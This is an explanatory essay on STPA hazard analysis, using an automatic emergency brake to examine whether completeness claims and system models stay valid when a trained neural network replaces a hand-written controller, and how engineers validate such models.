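# How valid is the system model behind a completeness claim when the controller is a trained network?

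## The completeness claim and the system model it rests on

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which analysts look for the ways a system could cause harm before it does. They work from a *system model*, a description made up of diagrams, tables and text, because the system often does not exist yet and nobody can inspect every state of a real machine. When the analysts finish, a regulator or a customer will ask whether they found everything. If they answer "yes", they are making a completeness claim, which depends on the model as much as on their diligence.

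System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for systems that involve a lot of software and many people. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) presents it as a remedy for a weakness in older methods, in which analysts split a system into components and examine how each could fail. Accidents can also happen when no component fails. In one of the handbook's examples, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The engineers knew that the legs produced such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. Analysts using STPA therefore model a system as controllers acting on processes, and look for ways control can go wrong.

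### The four steps, applied to an emergency brake

Automatic emergency braking is a small enough system to show the whole method. As *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it, the system brakes on its own if a collision is about to occur and the driver does nothing or reacts too slowly. Suppose first that programmers wrote the controller by hand. Sensors measure the distance *d* to the object ahead and the closing speed *v*. The software divides one by the other to get the time to collision, *d/v*, and commands full braking when the result falls below 1.2 seconds. (The threshold is only illustrative, and real designs are more elaborate. The controller in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) has two levels of partial braking before full braking, and a collision warning as well.)

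**Losses and hazards.** Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by identifying losses and hazards. A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a data leak. A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In the car example in *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020), the losses include death or serious injury and damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it. The hazards include "vehicle does not maintain safe distance from nearby objects" (H-1 below) and "vehicle exceeds safe operating envelope", which covers speed and forces (H-3). A car two metres behind a lorry at motorway speed is in a hazardous state even if the lorry never brakes. Under these definitions, brake failure is a cause of a hazard, so it belongs in a later step. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards,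 each stated for the system as a whole.

Next the analysts draw the *control structure*, which is the system model that STPA uses. It consists of controllers, controlled processes, the control actions that go down from controllers to processes, and the feedback that comes back up. In the braking example, the driver and the emergency braking controller can both command the brakes, and the car's motion is the controlled process. The 2022 braking analysis also includes a speed controller that works the throttle. The braking controller sends a status signal so that the speed controller can stop accelerating while the brakes are on.

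Each controller in the diagram contains a process model and a control algorithm. The *process model* is the controller's representation of the current state and workings of the process it controls. In the hand-written version, it is two stored numbers, *d* and *v*. The *control algorithm* is the rule that turns the process model into an action, here the comparison with 1.2 seconds. Feedback from the radar updates the process model, the algorithm selects a command, the brakes change the car's motion, and the radar measures the new distance. The wider term *control behaviour* means which action a controller takes in which situation. Anyone who has a designed controller's control algorithm can work out its control behaviour.

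**Unsafe control actions.** An *unsafe control action* is an action given, withheld, mistimed or wrongly prolonged in a context where that leads to a hazard. The analysts take each control action in turn and ask how each of these could happen. For the brake command the result might begin like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Example for the brake command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not command braking when the car is closing on an object and the driver is not braking | H-1 |
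| Given | The controller commands full braking when the road ahead is clear and another car follows closely | H-1, H-3 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller commands braking only after the gap has become shorter than the stopping distance | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes while the car is still closing on the object | H-1 |

The context in each entry determines whether the action is unsafe, since a brake command is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true state of the world, not the controller's estimate of it. "The controller brakes because it wrongly registers an obstacle" is a mistake at this step because it mixes the unsafe action with its cause.

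**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to identify *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action, or a safe one badly executed, comes about and leads to a loss. A safe action is badly executed if, for example, the controller commands full braking in time but the hydraulic pressure is too low. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe control action: the controller may break down physically, it may receive an unsafe command from another controller, its control algorithm may be inadequate, or its process model may be wrong.

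A car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a parked van. The controller commands full braking when the gap is 15 × 1.2 = 18 metres. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, a fair value for a dry road, it needs *v*²/2*a*, or about 14 metres, and stops with 4 metres to spare. On a wet road that allows half the deceleration, it needs 28 metres and hits the van at 9 metres per second. The radar measured correctly, the software ran as written and the brakes responded. The fault is that the process model has no variable for grip. The Handbook's list of reasons for a wrong process model includes this kind of fault, where the necessary information does not exist in the design. An analyst with the source code can find the omission in a few minutes, because the code shows which variables the model has.

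### Every hazard, and every hazard in the model

Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, divides the completeness question into "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, "how do you know?" He argues that the common methods cannot answer it. His own method starts with a written vocabulary of every object in the system description, every property of those objects and every relation between them. Analysts can then go through everything the vocabulary can express, and show that they have done so. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, finds it odd that people call completeness impossible, since any decent method comes with some test of relative completeness. The team should meet the test and then ask which phenomena it leaves out.

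An analysis has *relative completeness* if it covers every path to a loss that exists in its system model. The emergency brake shows that an analysis can provably meet this standard and still miss real hazards. A model of it might have a stationary obstacle, brakes that act without delay and a deceleration *a* that is always 8 metres per second squared. The car stops in time if *v*²/2*a* is less than 1.2*v*, which means *v* must be less than 2.4*a*, or 19.2 metres per second. The analysts can report that every approach above that speed ends in a collision and prove that the model contains no other collision. They can then truthfully say "We found every hazard in this model" (taking "hazard" in the everyday sense, which includes unsafe control actions and their causes). But on a wet road where *a* is 4, the real limit is 9.6 metres per second, so the analysis misses the collisions at speeds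 between the two limits, and "We found every hazard" is false. Checking the algebra more carefully would not reveal the error, because it lies in the assumed value of *a*.

*Model validity* is the degree to which the system model matches the real system in the respects the claim depends on. Every model leaves things out. A model of a car can omit its colour, but it must include grip and the speed controller. Without the speed controller, the control structure contains no path in which the throttle works against the brakes. Roughly speaking, the claim carries over to the real car only if the model includes every path to a loss that the car has. Ladkin (2010) makes the same point about assumptions in *OHA-Beispiel*. His analysis of a communications bus for road vehicles (the shared line over which sensors, controllers and brakes exchange messages) assumes that every data packet has a certain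 form. He warns that the hazard analysis may be invalid if the finished design does not satisfy that assumption.

*Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, an earlier study of the same kind of bus by Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, shows how much a first model can leave out. The analysts started from a description with 3 objects, 10 properties and 1 relation. They combined each of these 14 elements with 13 guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse", which gave 182 candidate deviations, and kept the 59 that made sense. This is exhaustive as a mechanical procedure, but only about 32 per cent of the deviations could be expressed in the description's vocabulary. As they added the missing terms, the share rose to 84 per cent after one refinement and 95 per cent after the next, by which time the description had 45 properties. These percentages count only deviations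 that somebody had already thought of, so they don't estimate how many the analysts had missed.

Ladkin's 2016 post also recalls a dispute over an example in one of Leveson's books. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that the example's hazard analysis was incomplete, and a colleague of Ladkin's, using Ladkin's method, then found features that Jackson had missed too. Ladkin advocates one of the competing methods, and this is a single example, but it illustrates why calling an analysis "complete" without further detail is of little use to a reader. Taylor's more informative standard, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, is that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated.

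### What the Handbook claims about coverage

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA, because it covers software and human operators, ensures that the analysis "includes all potential causal factors in losses". They do not state their claims relative to a model. They also report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the others found and many more. Even if that is true, STPA's longer list may still have gaps.

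The broadest statement is about STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the theory under the method. STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, the central one being that they result from inadequate control. The Handbook states that "No causes are omitted from the STAMP model". The surrounding text supports a modest reading, that the theory has a place for component failures, software, human error, management and safety culture. This is a much weaker claim than that an analysis will find every cause. For example, the wet-road collision fits under missing feedback, which STAMP includes, but somebody still has to think of grip to find it.

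Leveson and Thomas make an even stronger claim about unsafe control actions. They call the four categories "provably complete" and add that no other category exists. The passage gives no proof, but one is easy to sketch. In any context, a controller either gives an action or does not. If it does, the action itself, its timing or its duration may be wrong. Wrong amounts and wrong directions count as sub-cases of giving the action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a different list, with actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped prematurely, but all six fit into the four categories.

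So the claim is sound, but it covers only the four categories that form the columns of the table. It does not guarantee that the analysts listed every control action, and it does not limit the contexts they must consider, which are endless on a road. An analyst can fill in all four categories for the brake command and never consider a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

Leveson and Thomas are much more cautious about loss scenarios. The Handbook ends with a detailed guide to the causes of unsafe control, but they tell readers not to use it as a checklist because it is "almost surely incomplete". They also note that a control structure does not normally capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. They recommend systems theory, on which STAMP is based, for systems that people deliberately designed, where "the basic design is known and changes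 are controlled". They think a different theory is more suitable for systems whose design is unknown, such as the weather.

### A trained network in the controller's place

Now remove the hand-written rule and put a neural network where it was. The sensors, the brakes and the car stay the same. The result is a *trained controller*, one whose behaviour comes from machine learning and was not written down by designers. (Engineers can also train only the part that recognises objects and keep a written braking rule. In the version considered here the network does everything between the sensor readings and the brake command.)

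A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, the weights, often many millions of them. It takes in sensor readings *x* and puts out a braking level *f*(*x*, *w*), where *w* stands for all the weights together. At the start the weights are random and so is the braking. The engineers collect recordings of driving, and for each recorded situation *x* they supply the braking level *b* that they consider right. A computer then calculates the average error over all *n* recordings,

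*E*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*, *w*) − *b*)²,

and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes *E* smaller. It repeats this many thousands of times. Machine learning engineers call *E* a "loss", which has nothing to do with losses in STPA. Instead of recordings the engineers may use a simulator and a reward, for instance points for every collision avoided and a deduction for every needless stop. The computer then shifts the weights towards whatever braking earned more points.

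Either way, the engineers choose the data or the reward and the general shape of the formula, but not what the network calculates between the camera image and the brake command. The training procedure scores only the output, so any set of weights that gives good output will do. The result is a file of numbers. The engineers can read all of it and follow every multiplication, but no line is labelled "distance" or "grip", no line contains the 1.2 seconds, and no document states which variables the network tracks or what rule it follows.

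In the example of the parked van in the rain, the camera image shows wet asphalt, so the trained controller may well brake earlier on wet roads, which would make it better than the hand-written one. It may instead brake earlier in the dark, because most of the rainy recordings date from winter evenings, or it may ignore the road surface altogether. If the recordings contain no situation that separates these possibilities, all three versions can have the same error *E*. With the hand-written controller, the analysts could look up which conditions made it brake earlier.

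Replacing the controller with a trained network barely changes the first three steps of STPA. The losses and hazards are still those of the car. The control structure has the same boxes, although one of them now receives richer sensor input. Every entry in the table of unsafe control actions still makes sense as written, because the contexts describe the road and the traffic. In the fourth step, the analysts have to examine how the controller works internally. Leveson and Thomas ask them to distinguish a flawed implementation of the specified algorithm from a flaw in the algorithm itself, but a trained controller has no specified algorithm. They also ask which error in the process model could explain an unsafe action, but the analysts do not know what the process model contains, or whether the network has anything that could be called one.

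In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) respond to this by enlarging the system model. Their variant of the method adds data collection and the rest of the development process to the control loops, and it describes the network's functions layer by layer, which gives analysts more places to look for causes. The model's validity still depends on whether the description of what each layer is for matches what the layer does after training.

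STPA has always dealt with one kind of controller that nobody programmed, namely people. Leveson and Thomas model pilots and drivers with the same control loop, replacing the process model with a "mental model", and recommend that human factors experts help with the scenarios. They note that engineers can check an automated controller's algorithm to rule out the possibility that it wrongly assumes its last command took effect, but that this is harder to rule out for human thinking. A trained network appears in the diagram as an automated controller, but engineers can't check its algorithm in this way. Analysts also can't simply apply what is known about human error, since a network does not get bored or distracted. But they can run the same network on a million situations and examine every number inside it, which they can't do with a driver.

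The analysts could base a completeness claim for the hand-written brake on a control structure, a table of unsafe control actions, a stated process model and a stated rule. For the trained brake, they have only the control structure and the table. Which parts of the claim still hold without a stated process model and rule?

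## What the system model must get right for the claim to hold

The table of unsafe control actions can be checked more exactly than the rest of the claim because its entries have a formal definition. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), an MIT doctoral thesis, gives that definition and a procedure for filling in the table. Before this work, Thomas writes, analysts worked ad hoc, guided only by the list of types of unsafe control action. He had published a shorter version under the same title at Sandia National Laboratories (Thomas, 2012).

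### Thomas's formal structure

Thomas writes an unsafe control action as four items, (*SC*, *T*, *CA*, *Co*): the source controller, the type, the control action and the context. In his running example of a train's door controller, "The door controller gives the open-door command while the train is moving" becomes (door controller, provided, open-door command, train is moving). He then splits the context into variables and values. Train motion is a variable with the values "moving" and "stopped", and a full context assigns one value to every variable. A combination of the four items counts as unsafe only if it can cause one of the hazards the analysts have listed.

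In the thesis, *T* has only two values, provided and not provided. Thomas puts early and late commands in extra columns, and he handles duration by treating "stop opening the doors" as a separate control action. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) adds timing and duration to such tables as further types, to match the four categories of the *STPA Handbook*. Early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long", so the list that Leveson and Thomas now call provably complete once had a gap. Thomas reports that "applied too long" was added in 2011, after his procedure found unsafe actions that nobody had found before.

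To use the procedure, an analyst picks a controller and one of its actions, lists the variables with their values, and forms every combination. A computer can do this part. People then judge whether giving the action would be hazardous in each combination, and whether withholding it would be. Thomas calls the judging "essentially a trimming exercise", because the generated list includes all the hazardous actions and the team only has to remove the harmless ones.

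In the 2012 report, Thomas takes the variables from the wording of the hazards. The thesis adds a hierarchy, in which the analyst breaks each variable down into the things it depends on. For a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, one hazard is that the beam hits the wrong part of the patient. The irradiated area depends on the beam's target and the patient's position, which depends on where the table is and how the patient lies on it. For the emergency brake, an analyst who goes far enough would get from "safe distance" to stopping distance and then to grip. Thomas concedes that the approach "still relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables and values".

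### Thirty-two cells and the other thirty-two

One action of the emergency brake is the command for full braking. Three yes-or-no variables can describe its context: whether the driver is already braking fully, whether the car is closing on an object, and whether another vehicle is close behind. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts, and the table gives a plausible verdict on the command in each.

| Driver already braking fully? | Closing on an object? | Vehicle close behind? | Hazardous if not given? | Hazardous if given? |
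|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No | No |

The top row stands for four contexts, since the command adds nothing when the driver is already braking as hard as possible. Thomas shortens his tables in the same way. In the middle row, the car hits the object if the controller does nothing, and the vehicle behind may hit the car if it brakes. Under Thomas's formal test for such rows, a safe control rule must not give an action where giving it is hazardous and must give it where withholding it is hazardous, so no rule can satisfy the requirements where both are hazardous. Software can find these conflicts, but engineers have to resolve them by changing the design, here perhaps with gentler braking that starts earlier.

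The eight contexts and the four types of unsafe control action give 32 cells. A careful team can fill in every one and report that the table is finished.

Grip was not on the list of variables. Adding it as a fourth variable, with the values "dry" and "wet", gives 16 contexts and 64 cells, so a team that had a dry road in mind when it filled in the 32 cells covered half the cases. As the car approached the parked van, the hand-written brake acted in time on the dry road and far too late on the wet one, but the finished table has one late-command cell for both.

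"Half" is a share of the table's cells, not a measure of risk, which depends on how often it rains. If the analysts overlooked *k* relevant variables with two values each, a finished table covers 1/2^*k* of the cases, which is 6 per cent for four variables and less than 0.1 per cent for ten. Nobody can work out this figure for a real table, because nobody knows *k*. Thomas's superset includes only combinations of the listed variables, so trimming it can't add a missing variable such as grip.

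Analysts can partly protect themselves by choosing broad variables. In the train example, Thomas defines "emergency" as any condition that requires evacuation, so the table covers fire, smoke and toxic gas without a column for each. The brake analysts could replace "closing on an object" with "the gap is no longer than the distance the car needs to stop". This covers ice, worn tyres and a heavy trailer even if nobody thought of them, but the controller must then represent the stopping distance. Thomas makes this a design check by requiring the controller's process model to contain at least the variables that appear in the hazardous contexts. The hand-written brake fails the check because it stores only *d* and *v*. The trained brake has no list of variables to compare with the table, so nobody can carry out the check by reading the design.

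### When a finding about the model holds for the system

Suppose the analysts have found every behaviour in the model that ends in a loss. Their completeness claim also holds for the real car if every run *r* of the car that ends in a loss has a counterpart *m*(*r*) in the model that also ends in a loss. The analysts have then already found *m*(*r*), so they have covered *r* as well.

The condition still holds if the model also contains collisions that could never happen on a road. Engineers call a model an *over-approximation* if it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly others. Such a model guarantees that the counterpart exists, but the analysts must still classify its outcome correctly.

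The transfer condition is weaker than accuracy, because it allows a model to be wrong as long as its errors are pessimistic. Thomas notes that software could do the trimming by itself if every component had a behavioural model that was complete and accurate in all respects relevant to safety, but that models of physical components usually only approximate reality. Under the transfer condition, analysts could let the deceleration *a* in the braking model take any value between 1 and 8 metres per second squared, which covers most icy roads. Such a model misses few collisions but raises many false alarms. With *a* at 1, the car is certain to stop in time only below 2.4 metres per second (under 9 km/h), so the model classes almost all driving as unsafe.

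A system model can break the condition by omitting a controller or a channel between components, as when the analysts leave out the speed controller or the garage computer that can change the braking threshold. Physical channels, such as a hot exhaust pipe beside a brake hose, are easy to forget because a control structure normally omits them. Drawing an arrow wrongly does less damage than leaving it out. Leveson and Thomas point out that if analysts label a control action as feedback, they will skip it when they look for unsafe control actions but meet it again when they ask what happens if feedback is missing or late. If they never drew the arrow, they will miss it at both steps.

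The model may also lack an action. A team that lists only "full braking" will not consider a controller that brakes at 30 per cent until it hits the van. The Handbook's sub-cases for wrong amounts and wrong directions are meant to catch this omission. A missing context variable, such as grip, leaves every row of the table incomplete.

Finally, the model may include every action and context but be wrong about how the controlled process responds. In the dry-road example, the car stops with 4 metres to spare, a distance it covers in about a quarter of a second at 15 metres per second. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car hits the van even though the sensor reading and the command are both correct. Analysts can also misjudge a person's response, as they did in the Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment by assuming that pilots would counter a faulty command within seconds.

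### A controller that is free to do anything

None of these errors depends on how the controller reaches its decisions, which gives a sceptic a good argument that learning changes little. Failing to brake when the car is closing on an object is hazardous whether the decision came from a written rule, a tired driver or a trained network. Thomas says the hazardous actions he identifies in his train-door example apply whether the controller is a person or a program. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI systems, likewise does not try to establish at this step why an unsafe action would occur. Leveson and Thomas also call STPA a worst-case method, and they keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard would probably catch it.

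The system model can include a controller that is free to take or withhold any listed action at any moment, in any context. This free controller over-approximates every real controller with the same actions, so it can do everything a trained braking network can, whether that network responds to wet roads, to darkness or to neither. If analysts find every unsafe control action of the free controller, they have also found every unsafe control action of the network, without inspecting its weights. The list remains complete after retraining, provided the new network has the same actions available.

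Thomas also derives the safety requirements for a controller's behaviour from the list of hazardous actions alone, using the same two rules that reveal conflicts. The derivation uses no process model or control algorithm, so an engineer can write "the controller must command braking when the car is closing on an object, the driver is not braking and nobody is close behind" before deciding whether to program the controller or train it.

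This argument holds for the table of unsafe control actions. If the analysts have the correct controllers, channels, actions and variables, a trained controller does not make the table any less complete. Analysts can also begin STPA without knowing what is inside the network. But a completeness claim usually covers more than this table, and people who ask for one usually want to know whether the car is safe.

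### Where the free controller stops helping

The argument depends on a list of actions. A brake has one quantity to set, so "too little" and "too much" cover the possibilities for a single command. Sequences of commands are harder to cover. A network that sets one of ten braking levels ten times a second has 10^20 possible sequences over two seconds, and some of them, such as rapid pumping on a wet bend, may be dangerous even though no single command in them is. Analysts can still group these sequences into categories. With a language model that writes and runs programs, every program is a different action, and analysts cannot say in advance what the programs do. The free controller "may run any program", so the entry becomes "runs a harmful program in a context where it does harm", which is true but does not help an engineer work out what to prevent.

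Contexts are a subtler problem. The verdict on each cell depends on the world, so the list itself is unaffected if the network reacts to darkness or to a picture of a car on a billboard. If it brakes for the billboard, the table already has an entry for braking on a clear road with a vehicle close behind. The difficulty comes when somebody uses the table to organise evidence. The hand-written brake reacts only to *d* and *v*, so one test can stand for every situation with the same *d* and *v*. A network may behave well on a hundred recordings from one cell and badly on the next one from the same cell, because they differ in something that no column expresses. In *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, the context consists of values of the controller's process model variables. Analysts of a trained controller have to supply the variables themselves, with no assurance that the network distinguishes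 situations by the same variables.

The argument fails outright at loss scenarios, because a scenario needs a cause. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a set of teaching slides, describes a formal way to construct them. In one class of scenario, the input correctly showed the context but the controller still gave the unsafe command. The analyst must then ask, "Why would <controller> make this decision?" The quick way to answer is to ask subject-matter experts, who needed less than 15 minutes in a real project. They explained, for example, that the controller is designed to fall back on a default under some condition and ignore its other inputs. The more rigorous way is to use a generic model of a controller and look for an explanation in each of its parts, which are its responsibilities, decision rule, process model, interpretation of new information, internal modes and inputs.

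Both ways assume that somebody knows the design. Nobody designed the trained brake to fall back on a default, so its engineers may have no answer after 15 minutes or 15 weeks. The generic model shows the analyst the right places to look, but for a network the entries for the decision rule and the process model are guesses. Qi and colleagues add that the root cause of a machine learning failure may lie in the architecture, the training process or the data, and that engineers cannot fully identify it by watching failures in operation. The free controller model explains every unsafe action by saying the controller was free to take it, which doesn't show an engineer what to repair.

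Thomas's thesis offers a partial workaround. Software can use the context table to generate the process model flaws that would explain each unsafe action. For the withheld brake command, it would produce "the controller wrongly takes the road to be clear" and "the controller wrongly takes the driver to be braking". In a programmed controller, each flaw points to a variable that an engineer can trace back to a sensor. For a network, each flaw is a hypothesis about what the network represents, and experiments are needed to find out whether networks hold anything like a process model. The method also generates only flaws in the variables listed in the table. If the table has no column for light, the method will miss "The controller brakes late because most wet roads in its training data were dark". Thomas acknowledges that people still have to identify the causes behind the basic scenarios.

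The last gap is assurance, because the requirements specify what the controller must do but give engineers no reason to believe it does it. Engineers can check a programmed controller by comparing the requirement with the written rule, and Thomas shows how software can make the comparison if the rule is in a formal language. The model with the free controller can't provide this assurance, because it includes a controller that drives into every obstacle it meets. To conclude anything about the safety of the actual car, the analysts must either show that its network can't do everything the free controller can, which requires knowing how the network controls the car, or add a safeguard that works whatever the controller does.

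One such safeguard is a mechanical interlock that Thomas suggests for the Mars Polar Lander, which would prevent the engines from shutting down before the craft has physically landed. It would work equally well with a trained thruster controller. The lander is an easy case because its interlock only has to block one command in one state. An interlock for the emergency brake would have to force braking in some contexts and forbid it in others, and in the middle row of the table it would have to do both.

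### Drivers and pilots also have hidden process models

Defenders of STPA can reply that analysts have always modelled pilots and drivers without having specifications for them, and that the results have been useful enough for the aviation, nuclear power and defence industries to adopt the method.

Researchers have found that this part of STPA needs work. Montes (2016), in the thesis *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, calls the method "systems-based and complete" but says in the same sentence that it could use more guidance on how people contribute to accidents. His extension follows a decision through the controller, from the available information through detection, the process model and the control algorithm to the generation of an action, and adds outside factors such as workplace design and organisational pressure. *Engineering for humans*, France's 2017 MIT thesis,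 developed another extension and showed that analysts can use it to compare how different system designs would affect safety through the operator's behaviour. France and Thomas (2017), in the conference paper *Engineering for Humans*, applied the same extension to the pilots' pitch control in scenarios from the crash of Air France flight 447, aiming to explain why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person who takes it.

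Analysts of human operators can ask how a situation looked from the cockpit because they have eyes, fear and a limited memory too, and psychologists have measured how people's attention fails. Thomas gives an industrial example in his 2012 report. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, operators released hydrocarbons through a stack into the open air instead of following the standard venting procedure. Supervisors had encouraged the shortcut because it made start-up much faster, and it had worked many times before. Any analyst who has worked under a deadline can understand those reasons. Thomas argues that the behaviour was predictable and preventable given this context, though it looks like random error without it.

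Driver licensing depends on the same background. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and infers how she will drive for decades. This is reasonable because people who can handle a roundabout in daylight can almost always handle one at dusk, which examiners know from long experience with other people. They have no comparable experience with newly trained networks, so when a network passes the same test, it shows only that the network can drive the test route.

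Models of human operators are also partly unvalidated, yet industries have accepted them. Thomas quotes a critic of human reliability studies who observed in 1990 that simulators cannot reproduce "decision making under fire and uncertainty", and a second author who complained that data on how people perform in complex systems remained scarce. He also mentions that Boeing tried to quantify pilot error as early as 1968 and found people too complex to assess accurately.

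The comparison shows that a hidden process model is no reason to exclude a controller from STPA. It doesn't show that analysts can find a trained controller's loss scenarios as well as they find a person's, because the extensions by Montes and France rely on knowledge about people. Someone would have to develop similar knowledge about networks, and what they learn about one network might not apply to the next the way knowledge of one pilot applies to another.

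### Can any model be shown to match the world?

Some philosophers would say that this problem is older than trained controllers. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof of correctness connects a program to a specification, and that both rest on a model of the world. The proof does not establish how well that model fits the world. In one of his examples, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack in 1960 after detecting the rising moon. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer went further. He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but that a program running on a machine is a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical process will do. Defenders of verification replied that a proof is still worth having if it states its assumptions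 about the machine.

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that models of natural systems cannot be validated. Natural systems are open: scientists never know all the inputs, and more than one model can fit the same observations. Agreement with the data therefore supports a model without establishing that it is true. The same objection applies to a model of a car on a road, which is also an open system. Over-approximation weakens the objection because analysts no longer need a true model, but they still need the real car to do nothing that the model excludes. No finite set of observations can prove such a universal claim about an open system.

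Scientists routinely understand things through models they know to be false, such as gases made of point-like molecules. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods" and asks whether they are true enough for their purpose. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify that a system is safe to deploy. They ask the developer to search the safety case for idealisations and justify each as true enough for the decision at hand. They also distinguish felicitous falsehoods from ordinary assumptions, which may turn out to be true. A felicitous falsehood is deliberately inaccurate because the inaccuracy makes the structure of the problem easier to see.

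By this standard, the constant deceleration of 8 metres per second squared is true enough for a dry test track but not for a public road in autumn. The free controller is also false, since no real brake behaves that badly. It is still true enough for listing unsafe control actions, because there it can only err on the side of caution, but it is useless for explaining them.

"True enough" could easily become an excuse, and Barrett and colleagues provide some protection against that. They give reviewers a list of suspicious questions, including "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" Leaving grip out of the braking model is a fair example of such narrowing. They also ask the person who decides on deployment to keep a register of what he or she does not understand. Each entry records how far the person understands the item and whether the decision depends on understanding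 it. Ignorance is acceptable if the decision doesn't depend on that understanding. Otherwise, the person must close the gap, give good grounds for trusting someone else's understanding, or refrain from deciding.

There is little evidence so far that this works. The team tried its own method on two scenarios and found that the method could be applied and that the search for felicitous falsehoods was among the most valuable additions to current practice. One scenario concerned a fictional robotics company, so nobody could check whether simplifications accepted as true enough were in fact true enough. The team also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but has not yet given them to anyone.

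The register at least has a definite place for the trained brake's hidden process model. A manager approving the table of unsafe control actions can write "not grasped, and the decision does not depend on it" there. Approving the loss scenarios, or a claim that the brake meets its requirements, does depend on the process model, and calling it "true enough" requires evidence from the real system.

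## How safety engineers validate system models, and how well it works

Safety engineers gathered evidence about their models long before anyone trained a brake controller. Some of their checks only compare one part of a model with another. These checks can confirm that every control action has a sender and a receiver, that every unsafe control action leads to a listed hazard, and that no cell of the table is empty. Software can do most of this. Many engineers call such checks verification, and they show that a model is well formed. The braking table is well formed even though it omits grip, because all 32 of its cells are full. Validation means checking that the model matches the system.

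In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) list many flaws in quantitative risk assessment, the practice of putting probabilities on accidents, and distinguish internal inconsistency from mismatch with reality. They drew the list from standards, academic papers, published peer reviews and their own experience, and say that many of the flaws apply equally to assessments without numbers. A reader can find internal inconsistency, such as two chapters that rest on different assumptions, from the report alone. Finding a mismatch with reality requires examining the system. For example, the analysts may have worked from a wrong or misunderstood description of it, or assumed that whatever the designers intended is safe. Rae and colleagues class an assessment with either kind of flaw as "invalid", meaning that the uncertainty from the flaws far outweighs the uncertainty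 the assessment was supposed to investigate.

### What each method can detect

Standards depend most on expert review, in which engineers read the analysis and look for what is missing or wrong. Rae and colleagues examined guidance for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil and gas, and found that all of it relies on peer review for quality control. Reviewers are good at spotting omissions they have met elsewhere. For example, one who has worked on brakes in Norway would probably ask about ice. But reviewers usually read the same documents the analysts used, so if the drawing leaves out the garage computer, they are likely to miss it too. They also can't supply knowledge that the whole profession lacks. Rae and colleagues want more review, but they call telling good assessments from bad ones "a black art".

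In a walkthrough, analysts go through each arrow in the control structure with the people who run or maintain the system, asking what happens in practice. This can reveal where the job differs from the procedure, as with the venting shortcut at Texas City, which the operators knew about. It also brings in phases of use that designers forget. Rae and colleagues give start-up, maintenance and disposal as examples, and count it as a serious flaw if nobody consulted the designers, maintainers and operators. A mechanic could tell the brake analysts that the garage computer can change the threshold, but probably not that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, because he has never had a reason to time them.

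Analysts can also check whether the model covers each cause recorded in past accidents. Dallat's *Beyond Likelihood and Consequence* describes such a comparison for Net-HARMS (the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System). Analysts using this method break work down into tasks, ask how each task could go wrong, and then ask what new risks arise when those risks interact. When applied to a five-day rafting and camping trip for schoolchildren, the method could identify almost all the contributory factors in a separate set of accident data. This result is encouraging, although people who know a field well have usually read about its accidents before they start the analysis.

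Records contain only what has already happened, and when accidents are rare, engineers can learn little from a record with none. Rae and colleagues give the example of an assessment that predicts one accident in a million years for a plant that will run for forty. The chance of forty years without an accident is 99.996 per cent if the prediction is right and still 96 per cent if the true rate is a thousand times higher, so an accident-free record barely helps to distinguish the two cases. Monitoring a new system in use adds to the record, but only after people have started to depend on it.

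A second team can analyse the same system without seeing the first team's results. The overlap between the two lists of hazards then gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch is marked. If the first team finds *a* hazards, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. For example, if the teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 50. The two lists contain 46 different hazards, so both teams missed about 4.

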